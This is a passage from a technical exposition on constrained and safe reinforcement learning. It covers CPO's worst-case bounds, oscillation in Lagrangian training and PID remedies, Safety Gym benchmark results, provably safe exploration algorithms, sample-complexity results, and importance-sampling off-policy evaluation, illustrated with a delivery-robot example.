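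With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the square root is 0.141 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so for ε = 1 the permitted excess is about 1,400. If the cost per step is never more than 1, the bound doesn't rule out any policy, because the total discounted cost can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100 even if the robot is unsafe at every step.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible total cost | Excess permitted by the bound (κ = 0.01, ε = 1) |
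| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 |
| 0.995 (the 2017 experiments) | 200 | 5,600 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 141,000 |

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because errors build up in two ways. A small change in the policy at each step can take the robot to different states, and this drift grows with the number of steps. The cost of being in those states then adds up over the same number of steps. The permitted excess therefore grows roughly as the square of the horizon.

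The value of ε could be much smaller than 1. At γ = 0.99, ε would have to be below 0.004 for the bound to limit the excess to 5. But ε is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited, so nobody can measure it from the data. Taking smaller steps would also tighten the bound, but with ε = 1, limiting the excess to 5 would require a κ about 78,000 times smaller than 0.01, and training would make hardly any progress.

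Achiam and colleagues derived an update that meets the limit every time, provided the first policy does. It adds to the predicted cost a penalty for moving away from the current policy. They didn't use this update because the penalty is so steep when γ is close to 1 that the steps would be too small in practice. They used CPO, an approximation, instead, and "near-constraint satisfaction" in their abstract refers to CPO's weaker bound.

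Under the theorem, the excess doesn't accumulate over training, because each update aims for d again rather than for the cost of the previous policy, and an engineer can lower the bound by reducing κ. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular policy meets the limit, and it doesn't apply to recovery steps. It also assumes exact averages, although CPO estimates them from a finite sample. A Seldonian guarantee would state a probability that accounts for the sampling. The close tracking in the 2017 curves is therefore an experimental finding, since the theorem allows much worse tracking.

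### Why Lagrangian training oscillates

The Lagrangian method is simpler than CPO. The delivery robot's version found the best policy for each λ before changing λ again, which would take far too long with a neural network. Instead, the policy and λ change together. In each round, the policy takes one small step in the direction that most increases the reward minus λ times the cost. Then λ changes according to

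λ ← max(0, λ + K · (cost − d))

where K sets the speed. CPO also computes a price for cost inside each update, but it starts from scratch every time, whereas here λ carries over from round to round.

A simple model shows what goes wrong. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and that, in each round, pursuing reward raises the cost by 4 while each unit of λ lowers it by 1. The cost is then steady when λ = 4. Suppose also that K = 0.1 and that λ = 0 when the cost first reaches the limit.

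| Round | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost, standard update | 25 | 37.8 | 24.6 | 12.2 | 25.8 |
| λ, standard update | 0 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Cost, with proportional term | 25 | 29.6 | 26.2 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| λ, with proportional term | 0 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 |

With the standard update, the cost keeps rising until λ passes 4, and by then the cost is almost 13 above the limit. The cost then starts to fall, but λ keeps rising to twice the value needed because the cost is still above the limit. Eventually the cost drops far below the limit, λ falls, and after 20 rounds the cycle starts again. As with the delivery robot, only the average over the cycle is close to the limit.

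Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this with ideas from control engineering. The standard update makes λ a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. The total is largest just as the violation ends, so λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. They found the same delay when they trained a simulated four-legged robot.

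Their remedy is the PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose name stands for proportional, integral and derivative. It computes the price from three terms:

λ = max(0, K_I · (total of past violations) + K_P · (cost − d) + K_D · max(0, cost − previous cost))

The proportional term responds to the current violation. In the model, with K_P = 0.5, a cost of 29 immediately adds 2 to λ, and this addition disappears as the cost returns to the limit. The cost peaks at 30.8 instead of 37.8 and then settles. The running total is still necessary because, without it, λ could stay at 4 only if the cost remained 8 above the limit.

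The derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before any violation. In the model, the standard λ stays at 0 while the cost climbs by 4 per round towards the limit. Adding a derivative term with K_D = 0.5 slows the climb to about 2.7 per round. The term ignores falling costs, so it never slows an improvement.

Stooke and colleagues also derive the effect of the proportional term mathematically. Let x be the policy's parameters and g(x) the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit. If training proceeds in very small steps, x obeys the equation of a damped spring:

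x″ + (A + β ∇g∇gᵀ) x′ + α g ∇g = 0

The last term pulls the policy back to the limit, with a strength α set by the speed of the running total. The bracketed term acts as friction. Without the proportional term, β is 0 and the only friction comes from A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost and may be weak. The proportional term adds friction in exactly the direction the cost changes. This derivation covers a constraint that must hold with equality, and a rigorous analysis of the full PID rule is left to future work.

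In their experiments, Stooke and colleagues also suppressed the oscillations by raising K_I, which makes the running total change faster. The swings in cost shrank and eventually vanished, but λ then jumped between extremes in response to random noise, and the robot earned less reward. With a proportional term and a moderate K_I, λ stayed fairly steady, so the policy could keep improving at the task in every round.

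### Safety Gym

In 2019 Ray and colleagues, including Joshua Achiam, the first author of the CPO paper, published Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for comparing such algorithms. The benchmark has 18 environments with constraints, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robots are a point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot called Doggo. The tasks are to reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of places. Depending on the environment, the robots must avoid dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every run, so a robot cannot memorise a safe path.

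Ray and colleagues tested CPO and two Lagrangian methods without proportional or derivative terms. One Lagrangian method updated its policy with TRPO and the other with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a simpler algorithm that also keeps updates small. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. Every step with an unsafe contact had a cost of 1, and the limit on total cost was 25 per run. The point and the car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds for each environment.

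They divided all scores by those of PPO trained without any constraint. The violation score counts only the cost above 25. For example, in an environment where unconstrained PPO had a cost of 125, a violation score of 0.593 would mean a cost of about 84, and a score of 0.026 a cost of about 28. These are the averages over all 18 environments:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation of the final policy | Cost rate over all of training |
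| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned much more reward than the Lagrangian methods, mostly by breaking the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it, so CPO ranked below the Lagrangian methods. They note that this contradicts the 2017 result.

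They think approximation errors prevent CPO from fully meeting the limit in nearly all of these environments, and they infer that the environments are harder than the earlier ones. But they did not isolate the errors in an experiment, and other differences may have contributed. They left out the learned predictor that had given CPO its safety margin in 2017. They also tuned each algorithm by hand and warn that the scores do not represent the best each could achieve. The Lagrangian methods had approximation errors too, but λ keeps rising as long as the measured cost stays above the limit, whatever the cause. CPO has no term that builds up over time in this way, so if its predictions are always slightly too low, it can repeat the same mistake in every round.

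The averages also don't show how little the Lagrangian methods achieved with Doggo, the hardest robot. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.0 on return and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054, about what a robot would get by standing still. CPO scored 0.552 on return, but its violation score was 1.065, worse than that of unconstrained PPO. The clearest success was with the point robot, where TRPO-Lagrangian kept 0.565 of the return with a violation score of 0.014.

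Ray and colleagues measured the cost over the whole of training because a robot that learns in the real world does harm while it learns. They counted every cost, not just the part above the limit, reasoning that equal total costs usually mean equal risk. Dividing the total by the number of steps gives a cost rate, which makes training runs of different lengths easier to compare. With a limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, the average training run met the limit if the cost rate was at most 0.025. They added that algorithms like these, which learn only from fresh experience, have to keep running into danger to learn about it.

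In his thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) considers Safety Gym useful for testing whether a learning procedure works, but not for judging whether a system is safe to deploy, because the benchmark's hazards are crude versions of those real robots face. Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power analyse hazards throughout the life of a system, and he writes that most AI safety researchers seem unaware of these practices.

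### What came after

According to Achiam's thesis, Safety Gym revealed the limitations of CPO and led to the work on PID control. Stooke and colleagues tested PID control on four of the environments, with cost limits chosen for each, and measured the total cost above the limit over all of training. The proportional term reduced this excess cost in all four environments at every speed K_I below 0.1, but at higher speeds the running total dominated. On Doggo's harder goal task, adding the term also produced combinations of high reward and low violation that the standard method did not reach at any speed.

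They also fixed a second problem. If a designer multiplies all the rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the right λ becomes 10 times larger, and every controller setting has to change with it. They rescaled the effect of the cost on each update to match the effect of the reward. Learning then proceeded almost identically when they varied the scale of the rewards by a factor of 100.

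Sootla and colleagues, who developed the safety-budget method Sauté RL, found no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian on their tasks, despite considerable tuning. On a goal task with the car, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID control, 16.7 with TRPO-Lagrangian, 16.8 with CPO and 19.9 with no constraint. Sauté RL averaged 0.2. Damping the swings in average cost does not by itself prevent bad individual runs, and the worst 1% had a cost of at least 83 with PID control, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

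Later trust-region methods have kept the structure of CPO but changed the constraint. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the highest cost at any single step of a run. They add the highest cost so far to the state and count only the amount by which a new cost exceeds it. These amounts add up to the highest cost of the run, so the usual formulas for total cost apply. To make violations unlikely and not just small on average, they require the mean of the highest cost plus k times its variance to stay within the limit. The probability of meeting the limit is then at least 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1), where ψ is the smallest variance of any policy. With ψ = 1 and k = 7, this bound is 98%.

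#### A limit of zero

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) addresses tasks in which any cost is a catastrophe, so the cost limit is zero. Lagrangian methods and CPO both have difficulty with this limit. In a Lagrangian method, λ can rise but never fall, because costs are never negative. CPO almost never finds a policy with zero cost inside its trust region, so many of its updates are recovery steps, which ignore the reward.

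Recovery steps can provably leave CPO stuck with a suboptimal policy. In one example, a system can enter a second state where one action is dangerous and another is safe and rewarding. The best policy enters this state and takes the safe action. But early in training the system sometimes takes the dangerous action, so entering the state has an expected cost, and a recovery step never makes entering more likely. If the initial policy enters the state with probability 0.1, CPO can never earn more than a tenth of the achievable reward.

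At each update, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) computes the largest reduction in cost possible within the trust region and requires only a fraction of it, 75% in the main experiments. It uses the remaining freedom to increase the reward. Some policy can always meet this requirement, so the algorithm needs no separate recovery step. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the ideal version converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward available at that cost.

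They compared the algorithm with ten others on Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, using five seeds and 20 million steps of training. A safe episode is one with no cost at all. These are some of the results for a car on the Circle task and a point robot on the harder Goal task:

| Algorithm | Circle: reward | Circle: safe episodes | Goal: reward | Goal: safe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
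| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 2.4 | 68% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.5 | 86% |
| PPO with PID control | 1.3 | 91% | −2.3 | 81% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 86% | 2.8 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 81% | 0.11 | 79% |

In 2019, CPO earned reward by exceeding its limit of 25, but with a limit of zero it is comparatively safe and achieves almost nothing. SB-TRPO offers a better compromise, but about a third of its episodes on the Goal task still contain a violation, although the stated aim is none. No algorithm came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when a policy is in use. They assume that training takes place in simulation, so they do not try to limit harm during training.

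#### A limit on the probability of a bad run

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to a chance constraint. The obvious way to limit the probability of a bad run to 2% is to count bad runs, but then only about one run in 50 carries any information, and the estimate is very noisy. They instead use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost, which every run helps to estimate. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any distribution and any x > 0,

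Pr(C(τ) ≥ μ + x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²)

To bring the right-hand side down to 2%, x must be at least 7σ. For example, with a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 2, the mean cost can be at most 11.

Each algorithm was trained 30 times on three tasks: a four-legged robot with a limited battery, a point robot among hazards, and a small frozen lake with icy tiles. A training run counted as safe if, on average over the second half of training, at most 2% of its trajectories exceeded the cost limit.

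| Algorithm | Battery: safe runs | Battery: reward | Hazards: safe runs | Hazards: reward | Lake: safe runs | Lake: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cantelli CPO | 100% | 81 | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 0.67 |
| CPO, counting bad runs | 0% | 203 | 0% | 12.1 | 7% | 0.96 |
| CPO with a CVaR constraint | 0% | 123 | 87% | 6.4 | 53% | 0.93 |

CPO missed the target almost every time, though its average rate of bad trajectories, between 3% and 6%, was not far above it. Cantelli CPO met the target far more often but earned 30% to 67% less reward than CPO. On the battery task, only 0.2% of Cantelli CPO's trajectories exceeded the limit, a tenth of what the constraint allowed. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would have predicted about one in a billion, so some of the caution in Cantelli's inequality is justified.

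Tangri and Calliess also extend the worst-case bound of CPO, and the factor 1/(1 − γ)² remains. Their experiments did not discount costs, and with γ = 1 the formula gives no finite bound. On the battery and hazard tasks, every training run ended with a policy that broke the Cantelli constraint. Most of these policies still met the 2% target, because the constraint is much stricter than the target.

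## Learning without breaking the constraint along the way

The owner of a delivery robot rarely knows the exact collision risks, so the robot has to learn the risk of the short route by driving it, which can cause real collisions. The CPO bound is too loose to help here. But when the states and actions are few enough to list, some algorithms can learn from experience while provably keeping every policy they run within the limit.

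Suppose the robot makes 100 trips a day and may have at most 5 expected collisions a day. Each day is one trajectory, which papers in this area call an *episode*. The true risks are still 0.10 on the short route and 0.01 on the long one, but the robot knows only the long route's risk. It therefore has one policy that it knows is safe, taking the long route every time.

### Pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

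The robot can start exploring on the first day. Even if the short route always ended in a collision, 4 short trips and 96 long ones would cause only 4.96 expected collisions. Once it has some data, the robot can replace this worst case with an *upper confidence bound*, which is the estimated risk plus a margin for sampling error. The table assumes the estimate equals the true risk and uses a standard 95% margin. A robot that rechecks every day would need a somewhat wider margin.

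| Short trips so far | Upper bound on the risk | Short trips allowed per day | True expected collisions per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.20 | 21 | 2.9 |
| 3,700 | 0.12 | 36 | 4.2 |
| no limit | 0.10 | 44 | 5.0 |

Planning with raised costs is called pessimism. The robot also needs optimism about reward, which means adding a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions. Without this bonus, a robot whose first few short trips happened to earn little would go back to the long route and never correct its low estimate of the short one.

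Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turned these two ideas into an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it has a safe policy and knows that policy's expected cost c⁰, which is below the limit d. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

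1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. It computes a margin √(Z/N) for each action in each state at each step, where N is the number of times the agent has tried it and Z grows slowly with the number of episodes and with 1/δ.
3. It raises each estimated cost by 1 + HS margins, where H is the horizon and S the number of states. It raises the rewards by an even larger multiple.
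4. It solves the linear program with these figures and runs the resulting policy for one episode.

The factor HS allows for errors in the transition probabilities, since these can affect which of the S states the agent reaches and the cost it incurs over the rest of the episode.

At first the margins are so wide that even the safe policy appears to break the limit. During this period the agent runs the safe policy and collects data, until that policy's pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between c⁰ and d. From then on, policies close to the safe one also pass the test, and more policies pass as the margins shrink.

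The reward bonus has to be large because the best policy may fail the pessimistic test for a long time. The proof mixes the best policy with the safe policy, using as much of the best policy as the test allows. The bonus raises the mixture's estimated reward to at least the best policy's true reward. The linear program chooses a policy whose estimated reward is at least as high as the mixture's, so any reward the agent loses must come from estimation errors, which shrink with experience.

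With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. The *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always running the best feasible policy, grows roughly as √K over K episodes. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√K.

The constants are far from practical, though. For example, a problem might have 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a safe policy whose cost is 2 below the limit. With δ = 0.05 and 100 million episodes planned, the formulas keep the agent on the safe policy for about the first 32 million, even if that policy visits the same states every time. The theorem is useful mainly for showing that safe learning is possible and how its difficulty grows.

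*DOPE* (2021) adds optimism about the transition probabilities. Its agent plans with the most favourable model the data still allow, but estimates costs pessimistically. Here too the planning problem may have no solution at first, so the agent runs a safe baseline policy for a calculated number of episodes.

### How to count violations

An agent with no known safe policy cannot avoid some risk of breaking the limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) studies algorithms for this case that are optimistic about cost as well as reward, so they subtract a margin from each estimated cost. The best feasible policy then always meets the limit under the reduced estimates, so the linear program always has a solution. But a delivery robot with no data on the short route would assume its risk was zero and take it all day, with 10 expected collisions.

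Efroni and colleagues measured such violations in two ways. If Cₖ is the expected cost of the policy in episode k, then:

signed total = Σ (Cₖ − d)

total excess = Σ max(0, Cₖ − d)

Suppose one episode is 3 over the limit and the next is 3 under it. The signed total is 0, even though the second episode does not undo the harm to anyone the robot hit in the first. The total excess counts only the amount over the limit, so it is 3.

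Efroni and colleagues proved that the total excess grows at most as √K for their two algorithms based on linear programming. They could bound only the signed total for their two Lagrangian algorithms. When the delivery robot's multiplier oscillated, each cycle added 0 to the signed total but 20 to the total excess, because four rounds were 5 over the limit. Efroni and colleagues suspected that the weaker guarantee for the Lagrangian algorithms was not just a weakness of their proofs, and they left open whether Lagrangian methods could do better. The question matters in practice because engineers mostly use Lagrangian methods for large problems.

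Liu and colleagues also proposed a Lagrangian algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, for an agent that knows how low a safe cost is achievable but not which policy achieves it. In episode k, the algorithm aims below the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. Over K episodes, these margins add up about as fast as the estimation errors and cancel them, so the total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues. This total is again signed, so an agent that is 3 over the limit for 100 episodes and then 0.1 under it for 3,000 has a total of zero, even though its total excess is 300. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the limit in early episodes. Their comparison table lists the constant bound next to the √K bound for Efroni's linear programs, which makes OptPess-PrimalDual look strictly safer, but the √K bound is on the total excess.

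Later papers gave stronger results for Lagrangian methods. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) presented an algorithm whose regret and total excess both grow roughly as √K. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) answered Efroni's question for primal-dual algorithms, which adjust the policy and λ side by side. Its algorithm adds a regularising term, like the entropy bonus, so that the policy itself converges and not just its average. This removes the oscillation, so the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

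Even this stronger count only loosely limits the excess in any one episode. If the total excess were 10√K, it would reach 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.1 per episode, but most of it could come from the early episodes. Of the algorithms above, only OptPess-LP and DOPE limit the expected cost of every episode, and both need a safe policy to start from.

### How many episodes a safe policy takes

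Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, calculated how much experience an agent needs before it can return a good policy. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the agent knows both functions but not the transition probabilities. In the *relaxed* setting, the returned policy may fall short of the best reward by ε and exceed the cost limit by ε. In the *strict* setting, it may fall short on reward but must not exceed the limit. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of episodes are:

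relaxed: SAH³/ε²

strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

Here A is the number of actions and ζ is the Slater gap, the distance between the limit and the cost of the safest policy. The strict formula is easier to read as a product:

SAH × (H/ε)² × (H/ζ)²

The first factor, SAH, is the number of probability distributions the agent has to learn, one for each combination of state, action and step. The second factor accounts for the precision required. The total reward is at most H, so ε/H is the relative error, and halving it takes four times as much data. These two factors alone give the relaxed result, which matches the known minimum for problems without constraints.

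The third factor comes from requiring zero violation. To meet the limit despite estimation errors, the algorithm aims for a cost Δ below it, which sacrifices some reward. One way to lower the cost by Δ is to mix the best policy with the safest one, giving the safest policy a weight of Δ/ζ. Since the two policies can differ in reward by at most H, the loss is at most HΔ/ζ. To keep this bound within ε/2, the algorithm can set Δ to at most εζ/(2H). The agent therefore has to estimate the costs to within about εζ/(2H), rather than ε. Substituting this smaller error for ε in the relaxed formula gives the strict one, apart from a factor of 4.

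The table shows the effect for 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, ε = 1 and a limit of 5. The relaxed setting needs about 20,000 episodes in every row.

| Cost of the safest policy | Slater gap ζ | Episodes in the strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 125,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 500,000 |
| 4 | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 8,000,000 |

Stricter limits require more episodes, and halving ζ quadruples the number. The delivery robot's safest policy has 1 expected collision a day, so if the owner lowers the limit from 5 to 3, ζ falls from 4 to 2 and the robot needs four times as many episodes. At a limit of 1, ζ is zero and the formula gives no finite number.

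No algorithm can avoid the dependence on ζ. Earlier work proved a matching lower bound on the data needed by agents with a simulator that they can query about any state and action. Such a simulator can also produce ordinary episodes, so an agent that learns from episodes alone cannot need less data. In the best available bounds, the data required also grows with the number of constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) studies agents with a simulator and m constraints. Its relaxed bound grows in proportion to m and its strict bound in proportion to m³. The strict bound is an upper bound, so a better algorithm might need less data.

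"Zero violation" in the strict setting applies only to the policy that the algorithm returns, which is an equal mixture of the K policies from training. The proof therefore only has to control the signed total of violations, in which policies below the limit offset those above it. Suppose the delivery robot has 10 expected collisions a day for its first 50 days and 4.7 a day for the next 950. The average is 4.97, so the mixture meets the limit of 5. But the robot spent 50 days at twice the limit, and the mixture has a 5% chance of picking one of those early policies.

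Liu, Li and Yang motivate their work with the danger of collisions during training, but their theorem doesn't cap the cost of any particular training episode. Like Efroni's, their algorithm underestimates costs while it learns, and the small margin Δ makes up for this only on average. The algorithm also takes ζ as an input, so someone has to know beforehand how safe the safest policy is.

### From tables to a race car

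Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), an algorithm by Vignola and colleagues, applies the same pessimism to systems whose states vary continuously and so can't be listed in a table, such as a car described by its position and speed. It assumes that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. It represents uncertainty about this function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that narrows as data come in.

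SBSRL draws M functions at random before learning starts and treats each as a possible model of the environment. The pessimistic alternative, finding the worst function consistent with the data and requiring the policy to be safe under it, is generally too hard to compute. After every episode, SBSRL clips the M functions to fit the confidence bounds from the data. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps the expected cost below a slightly lowered limit in all M models.

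Instead of adding a reward bonus for exploration, as the table-based algorithms do, SBSRL requires the policy to pass through states and actions about which the model is sufficiently uncertain. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, the requirement has no effect. If no safe policy does, there is little left to learn safely, so the algorithm stops and returns the best safe policy it can find.

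The safety proof needs at least one of the M functions to be close to the truth. Suppose the closest one is off by at most w in each of the n coordinates of the state. The algorithm then has to lower the limit by

w · √n · H² · c_max / σ

where c_max is the highest possible cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The horizon enters as a square, as it does in the CPO bound. With 100 steps, 4 coordinates, σ = 0.1 and c_max = 1, lowering the limit by just 1 requires w = 0.000005. The number of samples needed to get that close grows exponentially with n. It also depends on a constant B, which bounds how far the true function departs from the prior model. With n = 4, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, one part of the formula alone requires about 9,000 samples, and the part that depends on w adds to this. Vignola and colleagues concede that the number can be large and report that far fewer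 samples were enough in practice.

Besides a safe starting policy, the theorems require normally distributed noise and a known value of B. The optimality theorem also requires technical conditions on how smooth the functions are and how quickly data reduce the uncertainty. Even then, SBSRL can only move gradually from its starting policies through other safe policies, so the policy it returns is nearly optimal only among those it can reach this way.

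In simulation, SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum and to balance a pole on a moving cart, using 30 sampled functions and five training runs per task. It met the limit in every episode and came close to the best reward. A version that applied the limit only to the average prediction violated the limit on both tasks, which is good evidence that the pessimism matters. The main experiments drew fresh randomness at every step instead of keeping 30 fixed functions, a shortcut the theory doesn't cover. In a separate comparison, the version with fixed functions also had no violations.

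In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15 that allowed light contact but not a heavy crash. Before learning began, the researchers drove the car with a safe but slow policy for about seven minutes, collecting 25,000 transitions to train the initial model. Over the next 75 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, SBSRL earned more reward than the initial policy and kept the measured cost within the limit. The version that used only average predictions had higher costs during training.

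The car had too many variables for a Gaussian process, so the researchers used five neural networks. They state that this version is a heuristic and that the theorems do not apply to it. The result shows that the approach can work on a real machine, but three training runs on one course are too few to estimate how often it would fail. This version also stayed within its limits in simulated benchmarks, including tasks from Safety Gym, over 25 runs per task. However, the initial data for those benchmarks came from a policy that could be unsafe, so the safety results cover only what happened after that data was collected.

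### What the agent has to know beforehand

All the guarantees of safety in every episode depend on a safe starting policy. An existing controller can often supply one, but someone has to establish that it is safe. This is easy when the harm is mild. If the delivery robot completes 59 trips without a collision, its owner can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 5% per trip. To show in the same way that a policy causes a disaster in fewer than one run per million, the owner would need about 3 million runs without a disaster. If the starting policy is unsafe, OptPess-LP will keep running it throughout its first phase.

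The agent must also observe the cost whenever it occurs. Liu and colleagues allow for noisy measurements, but the errors must average zero. If the robot's bumper misses 3 collisions in 10 on both routes, the estimated risks settle at 0.07 and 0.007. The linear program then allows the short route on 68% of trips, which leads to an expected 7.1 collisions a day. More data would not help, because the confidence interval would only narrow around the wrong value. The race car avoided this problem with a motion-capture system that measured every impact, which a car on a public road would not have.

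A wrong model class does similar damage. The table-based algorithms assume that the transition probabilities are the same in every episode. If a robot learns the short route in summer, its estimates will be wrong when the road freezes, but the algorithm will still treat them as reliable. These algorithms also assume that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The race car's measurements didn't contain all of this because of delays in its steering and in the motion capture, so the researchers combined several recent measurements and commands into one state of 45 numbers.

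For continuous or very large problems, the agent needs some assumption about smoothness as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) considers a rover that explores Mars and must be safe at every step. The rover starts in an area it knows to be safe and assumes that safety changes by at most a fixed amount per metre. If a spot has a safety margin of 5 and the margin can fall by at most 2 per metre, everything within 2.5 metres is safe. The rover enters a new spot only if it can also get back to the area it already knows. A narrow crevasse would violate the smoothness assumption, and the rover could drive into it after calculating that the ground there was safe. The method also assumes that each action has a single certain outcome, so the rover can rely on its route back.

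Finally, a limit on expected cost suits only harms mild enough to average. Five scrapes a day may be acceptable during learning, and the obstacles in the race car experiment were tyres. Such a limit is the wrong requirement for a power cut or a fatal crash. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) requires every transition to be safe. An action that looks harmless now can lead to a state with no safe way out, so the algorithm works backwards from the last step and allows only actions whose possible outcomes all appear safe.

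This requires more prior knowledge than limiting the average does. The agent needs a known set of safe states and actions to start from, and it must know in advance which states can follow each action, though not how likely each one is. Shi and colleagues explain that without knowing which states can follow, the agent might never try the best action because it wrongly believes that action can lead to disaster. It might also overlook a possible disaster and discover it only by causing it.

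## Judging an untried policy from old data: the digital marketing experiments

A company that picks online advertisements with an algorithm already has a policy in use and a record of how visitors responded. Before trying a new policy on visitors, the company wants to know whether it will earn at least as many clicks as the current one. The algorithms in the previous section gather new data as they learn, but here the company has to decide from old data alone.

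*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a method for judging an untried policy and tests it on data from Adobe, whose software chooses advertisements for many large websites. "Off-policy" means that the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. The method calculates a lower confidence bound on the new policy's expected reward, which the company can compare with a baseline, usually the old policy's expected reward. In CMDP terms, the cost is the negative of the reward, and the limit d is the negative of the baseline.

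### Reweighting old trajectories

Suppose a website shows each visitor advertisement A or B on each of two visits. The old policy shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. The new policy would show A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. For simplicity, assume nobody clicks more than once.

| Advertisements | Probability, old policy | Probability, new policy | Weight | Chance of a click |
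| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, then A | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| A, then B | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| B, then B | 0.04 | 0.36 | 9 | 0.30 |

The weight is the new probability divided by the old one. For a visitor who sees B twice, it is (0.6/0.2) × (0.6/0.2) = 9. *Importance sampling* multiplies the reward of each old trajectory by its weight and averages the results. Among 1,000 visitors under the old policy, about 40 see B twice and about 12 of those click. Each of these clicks counts as 9, for a total of 108. Under the new policy, 360 visitors would see B twice and 30% of them, also 108, would click.

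The estimate is unbiased, or right on average, because the old probability times the weight equals the new probability in every row. The first row contributes 0.64 × 0.25 × 0.10 to the expected weighted reward, and all four rows sum to 0.196, which equals the expected number of clicks per visitor under the new policy. The old policy's expected number is 0.124.

Real visitors also influence what happens next, and nobody knows the probabilities of their behaviour. But these probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and only the policies' own probabilities remain:

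weight = the product over all steps t of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The company therefore doesn't need a model of its visitors, but its log must include the probability with which the old policy chose each advertisement, as well as the advertisement itself.

In each state, the old policy must also sometimes take every action that the new one would take. If the old policy always showed A on the second visit, the data would contain no trajectory ending in B, and the estimate would average 0.04 instead of 0.196. Thomas and colleagues prove that when rewards are never negative, such gaps can only lower the expected estimate, so a lower bound remains valid. For a cost, however, the same error would make a harmful policy look safe. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), obtains upper bounds by subtracting each return from its highest possible value before reweighting.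 This also handles the gaps, because missing trajectories then count as having the highest possible cost.

Like the table-based algorithms, the method assumes that the environment stays the same. Thomas warns that if bacteria have become resistant to a drug since a hospital collected its records, the method will overestimate how well that drug works.

### From an estimate to a confidence bound

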